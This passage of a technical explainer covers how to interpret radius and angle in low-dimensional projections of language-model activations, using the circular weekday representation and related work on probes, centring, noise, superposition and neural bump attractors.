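# What Radius and Angle Mean in Low-Dimensional Projections of Language-Model Activations

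## Radius, angle and norm in a projected activation

Radius and angle are polar coordinates that researchers use to describe the internal state of a language model. The model computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text it reads. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what these numbers mean, often project the list onto a plane and plot it as a point. For some concepts, the points form a recognisable shape. The best-known case is the days of the week, which lie around a circle in calendar order, so the angle gives the day. The meaning of the radius, the distance from the centre, is much less clear. It may carry further information about the day, or it may be an artefact of how researchers draw the plot.

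### From text to activations

A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Mistral 7B, an open model used in much of the research on how models represent weekdays, has 32 layers.

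At each layer the model has one vector for each token, called the activation. In Mistral 7B it has 4,096 numbers. A token's activations at successive layers make up its residual stream, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as a running sum. The stream starts as a vector for the token's identity plus a vector for its position. Each layer computes a vector from the current total and adds it back. Some of what a layer adds comes from earlier tokens, so the activation at "Monday" can hold information about the words before it.

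After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the next-token probabilities.

### Tools for reading an activation

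Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are called components, and any two of them span a plane for plotting.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, with weights fit on labelled examples to predict some property, such as which day the text mentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* stresses that probing is correlational, so a successful probe shows that the activation contains the information but not that the model uses it.

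A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the approximation error and the number of dictionary vectors used, and many of the vectors come to represent one recognisable thing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples, including a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

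Steering means changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. When researchers strengthened the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude wrote about the bridge.

### Three lengths

Let h be an activation, and let m be the centre, a vector of the same size that is usually a mean of many activations. Let P be the projection onto the plane, a matrix whose two rows are the plane's axes, each of length one and at right angles to the other. The position of the activation in the plane is then

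z = P(h − m).

This z has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂. The radius is its length, r = √(z₁² + z₂²), and the angle is its direction, measured anticlockwise from the first axis. At the centre the radius is zero and the angle is undefined.

Three different lengths could be called the "size" of an activation: the norm of the whole activation, ‖h‖; the norm of its projection, ‖Ph‖; and the radius, ‖P(h − m)‖. Suppose a model has only three numbers per activation, with h = (3, 4, 12), and let the plane be the first two coordinates, with the centre at (3, 3) in that plane. The norm of the whole activation is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. The norm of the projection (3, 4) is 5. This projection lies one unit directly above the centre, so the radius is 1 and the angle is 90 degrees. The table adds three variations on this activation, with the same plane and centre.

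| Activation | Norm of the whole | Norm of the projection | Radius | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 5 | 1 | 90° |
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 90° |
| (3, 3, 12) | 12.7 | 4.2 | 0 | none |
| (6, 8, 24) | 26 | 10 | 5.8 | 59° |

Setting the third coordinate to zero reduces the norm of the whole activation from 13 to 5 but doesn't change the radius. Moving the point to the centre reduces the radius to zero and barely changes either norm. Doubling the activation doubles both norms, but it multiplies the radius by nearly six and changes the angle by 31 degrees, because the centre stays fixed. A finding about one of these lengths therefore doesn't apply to the others without further argument.

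Radii from different models or layers come in different units, so a raw value such as 5.8 says little by itself. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, use a normalised radius instead. They average the activations for each weekday over many prompts of the type "On Monday, she missed her train", and draw a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. This curve is the ring. Its centre is the mean of the seven averages. A spoke is the line from the centre through one day, and an arc is the stretch of ring between two days. The normalised radius is

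r / R(θ),

where R(θ) is the distance from the centre to the ring in the direction θ of the activation. It is 0 at the centre, 1 on the ring and more than 1 outside. If the ring in the example above passed two units above the centre, the activation (3, 4, 12) would have a normalised radius of 0.5.

The divisor depends on the direction because the ring is not a perfect circle. Seven evenly spaced days would be 51.4 degrees apart, but in one of the prompt sets Gupta and colleagues used, the gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 44 to 60 degrees.

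### The discovery of the weekday ring

Many interpretability researchers had worked on the assumption that a model represents each concept as a single direction in activation space, with a longer step in that direction meaning more of the concept. This is the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need two or more directions.

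Engels and colleagues began with how a sparse autoencoder should represent a circle. Two dictionary vectors can reconstruct any point in a plane, but nearly every point then needs both, and training penalises each vector in use. The autoencoder does better with many vectors spread around the circle and only a few active at a time. Neighbouring vectors then point in similar directions, so a circular concept should leave a cluster of similar vectors in the dictionary. They first tested this on artificial data with two circles in separate planes, and clustering the dictionary recovered both circles almost exactly.

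They then applied the method to two real models. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they took the roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors of an existing autoencoder at layer 7, grouped them into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them, and inspected about 500 by hand. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders, with 65,536 dictionary vectors each. At layer 8, they linked every vector to its two nearest neighbours, removed links between vectors whose directions differed too much, and inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters that remained.

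To inspect a cluster, Engels and colleagues ran text through the model, rebuilt each activation from that cluster's vectors alone, and plotted the principal components of the result. In each model, one cluster placed the days of the week in calendar order around a ring. The ring was clearest in the second and third components, and they call the first an "intensity" direction. In Mistral, the word "weekend" landed between Saturday and Sunday. Both models also had a ring of months, and GPT-2 had one for the years of the twentieth century. Such rings seem to be rare, or at least hard to find, since they found no other shape in Mistral's clusters that was as easy to interpret.

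### Why the days sit in calendar order

This procedure does not include the information that Tuesday follows Monday. The best available explanation is that the order comes from word statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation in mathematical form. It measures how often two month names occur near each other, compared with what their separate frequencies would predict. To a good approximation, the result depends only on the interval between the months. By this measure, January and February occur together about as often as November and December.

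The circle follows in a few steps:

1. Put the co-occurrence values into a table with one row and one column per month. If only the interval matters, each row is the row above it, shifted by one place.
2. The principal patterns of such a table are always waves around the calendar, and they come in pairs, a cosine and a sine of the same frequency.
3. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the interval grows, the strongest pair is the slowest one, which completes a single cycle per year.
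4. Simple word-embedding models, which give every word one fixed vector, learn the strongest patterns first. The vector of the i-th of n names therefore has two leading coordinates, a·cos(2πi/n) and a·sin(2πi/n), and these trace out a circle in calendar order.

The proof covers only word-embedding models, but Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape inside large language models too. Real text also comes close to the assumption. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) took a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens and replaced the co-occurrence value of each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, compared with 30 for a perfect circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*,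 Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) got a circle of months without a language model by applying PCA to a record of which month names appear in which passages.

The months still formed a circle in calendar order after Karkada and colleagues deleted every month-to-month co-occurrence from their Wikipedia statistics. Seasonal words are enough to recover the circle, since "ski" often appears near December and "beach" near August.

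These measurements are for months, but the argument also applies to the seven weekdays if their names show the same regularity. It explains the size of the ring, because the factor a depends on how steeply co-occurrence falls with the interval and is the same for every name in the family. It does not explain why one occurrence of "Monday" lands closer to the centre than another.

### Fitting a circular probe

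After finding a ring, Engels and colleagues wanted to read the day from any single activation. They used 49 calendar sums as prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", combining every starting day with every number of days from one to seven. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Meta's open model Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, although it also has the ring.

The circular probe is a linear probe with two outputs. Number the days α = 0 to 6 and give each a target on a circle of radius 1,

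circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

Next, take the activations at the weekday token and keep only their top five principal components, so that the probe has less room to fit noise. Writing W for the map from an activation h to those five components, the probe is the matrix B that makes the sum of

‖B·W·h − circle(α)‖²

over all prompts as small as possible. For a new activation, B·W·h is a point in a plane. Its angle, divided by 360/7 degrees and rounded, is the day.

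The probe's targets differ in angle but all have radius 1, so the fit counts any departure from 1 as error and suppresses variation in radius as far as it can. B may also stretch one direction more than another, which the projection P never does. Radius in a probe's plane is therefore a different quantity from radius in a PCA plane, even when both planes show the same seven days in the same order.

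Engels and colleagues also checked that the models use the circle. When they replaced an activation's position on it with the target for another day, the logits shifted towards the answer for that day. After steering Mistral over a grid of radii and angles, they concluded that it encodes the day in the angle. That conclusion does not explain why two activations at the angle for Monday can lie at quite different distances from the centre.

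### Candidate meanings of the radius

The radius may measure the strength or presence of the concept. Chris Olah sketches this idea in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where each point of a ring lies on a ray and moves along it towards a zero point as the concept gets weaker. The radius may instead measure confidence, one of the hypotheses that Gupta and colleagues test. A text that is ambiguous between Monday and Thursday would then yield a point in one day's direction but closer to the centre. The radius may also follow token frequency, with names common in the training text at one typical distance and rarer names at another. Or it may be a by-product that the model does not use, caused by the choice of centre, by unrelated content of the activation that also projects onto the plane, or by layer normalization, which rescales an activation to a standard size before a layer processes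 it.

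## What theory says distance from the centre could encode

Each candidate meaning implies a rule for where an activation should fall in the plane, and the rules give different positions for some texts. To compare them, we put the centre at the origin, give the ring a radius of 1 and space the seven days evenly. The point of the ring at angle α is then u(α) = (cos α, sin α).

### Strength as distance along a ray

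In the July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah revisits his team's earlier definition of a linear representation, which said that each feature has its own direction. He thinks this definition conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Only the second matters much for interpretability, and it has two requirements. A model must be able to represent several features at once by adding their vectors, and to represent more or less of a feature by scaling its vector, which Olah calls "intensity as scaling".

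Scaling puts a tight limit on what a ring can look like. The rule for the plane is

z = s·u(α),

where α gives the day and s, which is zero or more, gives the strength. This gives each day its own ray. Two points on the same ray must mean the same day, since otherwise a change of strength would also change the meaning. So meaning can only vary with the angle.

Olah adds that a bias can shift the zero point for all features. The rule then becomes z = s·u(α) + b, and the radius equals the strength s only if the researcher measures it from b. If the seven days are evenly spaced and have equal typical strength, the mean of their averages is b, because the seven vectors u(α) add up to zero. If Monday's typical strength were 1.7 and every other day's were 1, the mean would lie 0.1 away from b in Monday's direction.

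This is a requirement for a linear representation, but it doesn't show that the weekdays meet that requirement. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and Olah is not confident that the definitions will last.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a stricter version, in which an activation is a sum of features, each with its own subspace and each exactly zero on all but a small fraction of the data. In one of its experiments the feature is a circle of radius 1, so the radius is 0 when the feature is absent and 1 when it is present. If the feature varied in strength, its points would fill the disc. A histogram of radii could distinguish these cases, provided the centre is correct and nothing else in the activation projects onto the plane.

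Neither version explains what makes a weekday stronger in one sentence than in another. It might be how much the sentence is about the day, or the model's confidence in that day. Under the "spokes" hypothesis of Gupta and colleagues, the radius encodes confidence, so uncertainty reduces the radius but keeps the angle of one day. They tested this on weekday prompts against a "ring" hypothesis, in which uncertainty moves the activation along the arc between the days.

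### Averages of points on the ring

A model that is unsure of the day could also represent all the possibilities at once. Suppose it gives day i the probability pᵢ and averages the seven points of the ring with those weights:

z = Σ pᵢ·u(αᵢ).

Statisticians call the length of this average the mean resultant length, R. It is 1 when all the probability is on one day and 0 when all seven days are equally likely.

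If we measure angles from the midpoint between two days an angle δ apart, the days lie at (cos(δ/2), sin(δ/2)) and (cos(δ/2), −sin(δ/2)). An even split between them gives the average of these points, (cos(δ/2), 0), so R = cos(δ/2) and the angle is that of the midpoint.

| Even split | Days apart | δ | R | Angle of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday or Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.90 | Halfway between the two |
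| Monday or Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | 0.62 | Tuesday |
| Monday or Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | 0.22 | Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday |

With unequal odds p and 1 − p, the same calculation gives

R² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − cos δ),

and the point moves along the straight line between the two days as p changes. At 75% Monday and 25% Thursday, R is 0.54 and the angle is only 12 degrees from Monday's.

All three splits in the table are equally uncertain, with the probability divided evenly between two days, yet their radii range from 0.90 to 0.22. So even if a model followed this rule exactly, the radius would depend on how far apart the candidate days are in the week as well as on the model's confidence.

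Different beliefs can also produce the same point in the plane. An even split between Monday and Wednesday gives a point at Tuesday's angle with a radius of 0.62. So does a belief that gives Tuesday 68% and divides the rest equally among the other six days. Seven probabilities that sum to 1 have six degrees of freedom, but a point in the plane has only two. The model might represent the other four in directions outside the plane, where a researcher looking at the ring would miss them.

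For a belief that spreads smoothly around the circle, the usual choice is the von Mises distribution, the circle's counterpart of the bell curve. Its density is proportional to exp(k·cos(θ − a)), where a is the peak and k is the concentration. R is the average of cos(θ − a) under this density, which works out as

R = I₁(k) / I₀(k).

Here Iₙ(k) is a modified Bessel function, the average of exp(k·cos t)·cos(nt) over a full turn. R is 0.45 at k = 1, 0.70 at k = 2, 0.86 at k = 4 and 0.95 at k = 10. R stays below 1 for every k, because an average of points on a circle can't lie outside it.

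Researchers can also create such an average by accident. Suppose half the activations for "Monday or Wednesday" sit on the ring at Monday and the other half at Wednesday. Each has a radius of 1, but their mean has a radius of 0.62 and lies at Tuesday's angle, where there are no activations. A typical activation is therefore described by the average of the individual radii, not by the radius of the mean activation.

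### Evidence that adds up

A third rule keeps the von Mises distribution but stores k itself as the radius, so that z = k·u(a). This has a practical advantage when several independent clues bear on the same angle. Probabilities from independent clues multiply, so the exponents add:

k₁·cos(θ − a₁) + k₂·cos(θ − a₂) = (z₁ + z₂)·u(θ).

The combined belief is also a von Mises distribution, and its vector is the sum of the two clue vectors. A network can therefore combine evidence correctly just by adding vectors, and each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. *A model of cue integration as vector summation in the insect brain* describes the same scheme for navigation, where each directional cue is a vector whose length is the cue's weight.

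Unlike an average, this radius has no upper limit. Two equal clues for the same day give a radius of 2k, and two for days one, two or three apart give 1.80k, 1.25k or 0.45k. These are double the values of R in the table above, because averaging divides the sum by the number of clues and accumulation does not. So a clue for Monday and an equal clue for Wednesday add up to a vector that points to Tuesday and is longer than either clue alone.

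This rule makes sense for a compass, because two noisy readings on either side of north are good evidence for north. It makes much less sense for weekdays, since a text that mentions Monday and Wednesday gives no evidence for Tuesday. The rule assumes that small errors are more likely than large ones, which is seldom true of the names of days in a sentence.

*Discrete Stochastic Localization for Non-autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a similar geometry in language models that do not generate text strictly one token after another. Every token has an embedding of length one, and its score is the norm of the model's state multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the state and that embedding. When the norm is zero, all scores are equal and the prediction equals a base distribution. As the norm grows, the prediction can become arbitrarily sharp.

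For example, if seven tokens are placed on the weekday ring, the base distribution is uniform and the state points at Monday, the probability of Monday rises from 14% at a norm of 0 to 31% at 1, 69% at 4 and 96% at 10. The norm is measured from zero, so the result applies to a radius only where the centre is also at zero. According to the paper, the geometry is a supporting property of its method, and the method's practical success depends mainly on whether confidence stays informative about errors in a draft.

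### Bumps of neural activity

Neuroscientists have long studied a closely related question in the neurons that many animals use to track which way the head points. Each neuron fires most for its own preferred direction. In a ring-attractor model, neurons with similar preferences excite each other and inhibit the rest. Activity then gathers into a single bump, whose position around the ring stores the direction. The bump's height could naturally store certainty about that direction.

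In most bump attractor models, the bump has only one stable height, so it can store only a direction. *Encoding certainty in bump attractors* (Carroll, Josić and Kilpatrick, 2013) describes a model in which many heights are stable. Its bumps have the form A·cos(x − Δ), where x is a neuron's preferred direction, Δ is the stored direction and A is the amplitude. Each bump can be treated as a vector with length A and direction Δ, and adding two bumps adds their vectors.

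The bump's amplitude, A, persists only if excitation exactly offsets decay. This requires w = 2/(πg), where w is the strength of excitation between similar neurons and g is the gain, or how steeply firing rises with input. Every amplitude from 0 to 1/g is then stable, so the stable states fill a disc when plotted with A as radius and Δ as angle. Longer or higher-contrast cues start the bump at a greater amplitude, and taller bumps drift less under noise. Any amplitude above 1/g decays back to 1/g, so evidence cannot accumulate without limit.

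The exact balance is a weakness because, in these equations, an excitation 1% too weak makes the bump lose about 1% of its height per time constant, and half of it after about 70. Cihak and Kilpatrick (2024), in *Robustly encoding certainty in a metastable neural circuit model*, therefore replaced the neurons' smooth response with a staircase. With suitable thresholds, five steps give five stable heights. In the plane, these heights form concentric rings with unstable rings between them. A stronger cue pushes the state to an outer ring, so the radius still encodes certainty, but only in steps.

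This objection is weaker for a transformer. A recurrent network has to hold an amplitude steady for seconds, whereas a transformer computes an activation in a fixed number of layers and can attend to earlier tokens.

The biological evidence for amplitude as certainty is mixed. Basnak, Kutschireiter and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, recorded the bump in 15 fruit flies walking on a ball in virtual reality. The flies saw a bright visual cue, a dim one or none, in blocks of 200 seconds. Accuracy was measured as the mean resultant length of the offset between the bump and the fly's true direction. Brighter cues improved accuracy and progressively narrowed the bump, but its amplitude clearly rose only with the bright cue.

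Differences between individual flies are more direct evidence against the amplitude reading. Under the dim cue, flies with more accurate bumps had narrower ones (P = 0.01), but bump height did not correlate with accuracy (P = 0.18). In the model Basnak and colleagues fitted, a brighter cue lowers the bump by adding inhibition, but also raises it by strengthening learning that frees the most active neurons from inhibition. The results of a second experiment fit the amplitude reading better. In 13 flies that had both a visual cue and wind to steer by, the cue that gave better accuracy also tended to give a taller as well as a narrower bump.

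Pjanovic, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Sampling Methods with Attractor Dynamics in Spiking Models of Head-Direction Systems*, noted that the fly's bump does not seem to change in size in darkness, when uncertainty should grow. They proposed that the network draws quick samples from its belief, so uncertainty is reflected in how much the bump moves. The published version, *Combining sampling and attractor dynamics in spiking models of head direction systems* (2026), uses this to explain the wider bumps that others have recorded. The bump keeps nearly the same shape at any instant (about a millisecond), but averaging over 10 to 100 milliseconds blurs its positions together and makes it look wider.

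This is the same accidental averaging, but over time instead of over prompts. The 2026 model also lets the state leave the circle briefly when a landmark corrects a wrong direction, and recordings suggest that this happens in mice. A change in radius would then result from the correction and have no fixed meaning of its own.

### The size of a circle in corpus statistics

The rules so far concern single occurrences of a word. The co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues concerns the word itself, with one vector for all its uses. It starts from

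Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which i and j occur near each other. M is zero when two words meet as often as chance would have it. In the simplest case, training a word-embedding model makes the dot product of any two word vectors match their M.

If M depends only on the interval d between two names, call it C(d). The waves around the calendar then follow, and the slowest wave gives the familiar circle. For n names its radius is

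√(2λ/n), with λ = Σ C(d)·cos(2πd/n),

where the sum runs once around the cycle. So λ measures how much of a once-per-cycle wave the co-occurrence curve contains. A flat curve contains none, and the circle vanishes.

For months, an exponential decline fits the Wikipedia data well. With many names on the circle, the radius then approaches √(2σ/(1 + π²σ²)), where σ is the length of the decline in half-years. This expression is largest at σ = 1/π, a little under two months. A slower decline makes the months less distinct, and a faster one moves weight to waves with several cycles a year. The formula predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but usually gets their absolute scale wrong. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive.

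Token frequency drops out of this account. Karkada and colleagues also derive the circle from a hidden season t, with word i appearing at a rate

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where tᵢ is the word's own time of year and g peaks there. When they compare the co-occurrence of two words with chance, both factors P(i) cancel. A rare month and a common one should therefore sit equally far from the centre if they are equally seasonal. (A word's information gain, meaning how far its presence shifts the odds of the words around it, has to do with the norm of the whole vector and not with this radius.)

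The radius gains a meaning if the model is extended to give each word its own degree of seasonality, sᵢ, which multiplies g. To a first approximation, the word's excess co-occurrence with other seasonal words and its distance from the centre then both scale with sᵢ. Karkada and colleagues use a score of this type to find seasonal words. They treat a word's association with each month as a vector in that month's direction and add the twelve vectors. The angle of the summed vector gives the word's time of year, and they take a long summed vector as a sign of a clear seasonal signal.

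An irregular position can reflect an ambiguous word, and context can correct it. Most uses of "May" are the verb, which has no season, and this dilutes the month's statistics. "May" is out of place on the circle in the word embeddings, and also in Google's Gemma 2 2B when the prompt is the bare word. If the prompt begins "The month of the year is", the distortion in Gemma fades over the layers.

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from shifts around a cycle to other symmetries, which are sets of reshufflings of the words that leave their co-occurrence statistics unchanged. In 371 chorales by Bach, shifting every chord by the same interval, or turning major chords into minor ones by inversion, barely changes which chords occur together. Averages over these reshufflings account for 82% of the variation in the chord statistics. The theory predicts that the 12 major and 12 minor chords lie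 on interleaved circles of equal radius. The predicted vectors match the learned ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

The other new case is the night sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two celestial objects, the leading coordinates place the objects on a sphere. Embeddings from four astronomy books, totalling 131,000 tokens, matched the true positions less closely, with an average cosine of 0.55, but the agreement was still statistically significant.

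Equal radii follow from symmetry in general. The squared length of a word's vector within one of these patterns is a diagonal entry of a table that the reshufflings leave unchanged. If, for any two words in the family, some reshuffling carries one to the other, then all the diagonal entries are equal and every word lies at the same distance from the centre. Under this theory, differences in radius within a family indicate broken symmetry. Karkada and colleagues found an example among the years of history, which form an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers far more heavily than the surrounding years.

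### Two meanings of a radius near zero

Under the strength rule, a radius near zero means that the text has nothing to do with weekdays. Under the averaging rule, it can mean that the text is clearly about a weekday but leaves all seven equally likely. If radius reflects accumulated evidence, it can also mean that the text contains strong clues that cancel out. A sentence about volcanoes and the sentence "The parcel will come one day this week" could therefore land on the same point for different reasons.

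Both rules can also hold at once. Let q be the degree to which a weekday is present, from 0 to 1, and suppose the model scales the whole average by q, so that the radius is q·R. Measurements inside the plane then can't distinguish a faint but definite Tuesday (q = 0.62, R = 1) from a fully present choice between Monday and Wednesday (q = 1, R = 0.62), because both give a radius of 0.62 at Tuesday's angle.

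A coordinate outside the plane could. Suppose that every weekday also has a shared component c at right angles to the plane. The three coordinates are then

(q·c, q·R·cos a, q·R·sin a),

and the activations form a cone with its tip at "absent". The volcano sentence sits at the tip, (0, 0, 0). The parcel sentence sits at (c, 0, 0), in the middle of the ring but level with it. Dividing the radius by the first coordinate removes q and leaves R, up to the constant c. The "intensity" direction that Engels and colleagues saw next to the weekday ring would fit this picture, though their label does not establish that it measures presence.

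In the table, a radius of 1 stands for one clear mention of a day. Both uncertain cases involve Monday and Wednesday. "Even split" means the text leaves the two days equally likely, and "Conflicting cues" means it contains a full-strength cue for each.

| Reading of the radius | Weekday absent | Even split | Conflicting cues | Radius above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, which doubt reduces | 0 | Below 1, at Monday's or Wednesday's angle | No fixed prediction | An unusually strong weekday |
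| None: doubt moves the activation round the ring | No prediction | 1, at Tuesday's angle | 1, at Tuesday's angle | No meaning |
| Probability-weighted average | 0 if no day has any weight | 0.62, at Tuesday's angle | 0.62, at Tuesday's angle | Impossible |
| Accumulated evidence | 0 | 0.62, at Tuesday's angle, if each day has half a cue | 1.25, at Tuesday's angle | More evidence than one clear mention |
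| Corpus statistics, one vector per word | Near 0 for words with no weekly pattern | No prediction | No prediction | A name with a stronger weekly pattern than most |

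## How the centre and unrelated directions change both readings

The rules compared so far assume that the centre is correct and that nothing else in the activation projects onto the plane. Neither assumption holds in a real model, because researchers have to choose a centre, and an activation for "Monday" also contains information about grammar, topic and style, some of which projects onto the weekday plane.

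### What a shift does

Suppose an activation belongs at radius r on Monday's spoke, and something moves it by a vector b within the plane. The cause could be unrelated content or a misplaced centre, since a centre that is off by −b moves every point by b. If φ is the angle between b and Monday's spoke, the new radius is

r′ = √(r² + |b|² + 2r|b|·cos φ),

and the angle changes by δ, where

tan δ = |b|·sin φ / (r + |b|·cos φ).

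A shift along the spoke changes only the radius, unless it carries the point past the centre. The angle changes most when b is at right angles to the line from the centre to the new position. In that case sin δ = |b|/r, so the angular error can reach

arcsin(|b|/r).

For a point on the ring (r = 1) and a shift of 0.65, which is a typical size in natural text, the angle can be off by 40 degrees. Neighbouring weekdays are about 51 degrees apart, so an error above 26 degrees can make the wrong day the nearest one. The radius can be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.65.

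A shift shorter than 0.43 can't move a point from its place on the ring into a neighbouring day's sector, because sin 25.7° = 0.43. At a radius of 0.5 that threshold falls to 0.22, and a shift longer than the point's radius can produce any angle. The angle is therefore least reliable near the centre, which is also where several of the candidate rules place uncertain texts.

When the centre is misplaced by a small offset b, the radius changes by about |b|·cos φ, so the average radii of the seven days rise and fall once around the week. This pattern makes a misplaced centre recognisable.

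### Choosing a centre

The simplest centre is zero. Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe with no intercept, so it measures from zero. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reads a digit from the projected activation's angle around the origin and ignores the radius.

Activations often share a large component, which puts them all far from zero. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that, across 169 demographic groups, the norm of the mean activation was 0.95 times the average norm. This ratio would be near 0 for randomly oriented vectors and 1 for vectors that all point the same way. Subtracting the mean raised the overall correlation between the model's geometry and survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 at layer 17. But the correlation fell within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The paper kept the uncentred version because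 its analysis depended on comparisons within types.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) instead computed every geometric measure after centring. They did so because of earlier evidence that a few dimensions dominate similarity measures but contribute little to behaviour.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) points out that fitting a probe with an intercept is equivalent to centring both the activations and the targets by subtracting their means. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses such probes on a Llama model, one for the sine and one for the cosine. It computes a radius from the two outputs, and steers by setting a new angle and multiplying the old radius by a chosen factor.

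When a researcher subtracts a mean, the result depends on which texts the mean includes. The mean of all text is a reasonable stand-in for "no weekday", since most text mentions none. However, weekday sentences share other content, such as the language of news reports and opening hours, which can shift the whole ring away from that mean. Subtracting the mean of the seven weekday averages removes whatever the weekday prompts share, but it doesn't show where a text without a weekday would lie.

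The mean of a sample has a further problem if some days are more common than others. Suppose Monday makes up 40% of the sample and the other days 10% each. The equal shares of 10% cancel out around the ring, so the sample mean lies at 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 on Monday's spoke. Measured from there, a perfect ring looks like this:

| Day | Share of the sample | Radius from the mean of class averages | Radius from the sample mean |
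|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40% | 1 | 0.70 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 10% each | 1 | 0.85 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 10% each | 1 | 1.11 |
| Thursday, Friday | 10% each | 1 | 1.28 |

The most common day now has the smallest radius. A researcher could mistake this for an effect of token frequency inside the model, but it comes entirely from the choice of centre. This error is easy to make because standard PCA software subtracts the sample mean by default.

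If the weekday structure is a cone, as Engels and colleagues suggest, there may be no single correct centre. When the cone's axis is not exactly perpendicular to the plane, the middle of the ring moves as the intensity changes. Suppose that at full intensity the ring has a radius of 1 and its middle lies 0.3 from zero, and the researcher uses that point as the centre for all texts. At half intensity the radius is 0.5 and the middle lies 0.15 from zero, which is also 0.15 from the chosen centre, so the angle can be wrong by up to arcsin(0.15/0.5), or about 17 degrees.

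### Noise makes the radius longer

Unrelated content varies from text to text, so subtracting one fixed centre can't remove it. The simplest model treats it as noise. Let r₀ be the true radius, and add an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ² to each of the two coordinates. The errors cancel on average, but their squares don't:

average of r² = r₀² + 2σ².

Noise therefore lengthens the radius on average. Errors towards and away from the centre balance out, but a sideways error always adds distance.

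Scatter raises the average radius most when the feature is absent. With r₀ = 0 and normally distributed errors, the radius follows a Rayleigh distribution, whose mean is 1.25σ. A root-mean-square scatter of 0.65 ring radii corresponds to σ = 0.46. With that much scatter, texts without a weekday would have an average radius of 0.58 instead of 0, and texts on the ring would have an average of 1.11 instead of 1. A histogram of radii would have no peak at zero, even if the model represented "no weekday" as exactly zero.

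Averaging the positions before measuring the radius cancels the noise, but it also shortens the radius of any group that mixes different days, as in the earlier example of Monday and Wednesday. A better method is to estimate σ² from texts that share a day and subtract 2σ² from the group's average squared radius. This works only for groups; no formula can recover the true radius of a single noisy activation.

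### Interference between related features

Language models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature interferes slightly with the readings of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks and found that when features were independent, equally important and equally rare, their directions spread out as evenly as possible.

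If a model's other features had random directions relative to the weekday plane, their contributions to the plane would mostly cancel. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, k active features, each as long as the ring's radius, would make a combined contribution with a root-mean-square length of √(2k/4096) ring radii. For 100 features, this is 0.22 ring radii. A scatter of 0.65 ring radii would require about 865 features active on the same token, or fewer but longer ones.

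Prieto and colleagues show why interference need not cancel when features are correlated. They trained an autoencoder to compress a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a Wikipedia passage, and then to reconstruct the record. Let fᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the word's vector in the compressed space. Before the final step, the reconstruction of fᵢ is

‖wᵢ‖²·fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ,

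where the sum runs over all the other words and bᵢ is a constant. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the words were independent, the interference would be pure noise. The network could suppress it with a negative bᵢ and a final step that sets negative values to zero.

The words in real passages are correlated, so a passage's other words carry information about word i. In the cleanest case, a linear autoencoder has enough dimensions to capture all the correlated variation, and its reconstruction is perfect. Once the averages have been subtracted, the interference must then equal

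(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)·fᵢ.

It is proportional to the signal, so the related words supply exactly the part of the reconstruction that the word's own vector leaves out. This arrangement also needs smaller weights than giving each word its own direction. Prieto and colleagues found more of it in networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

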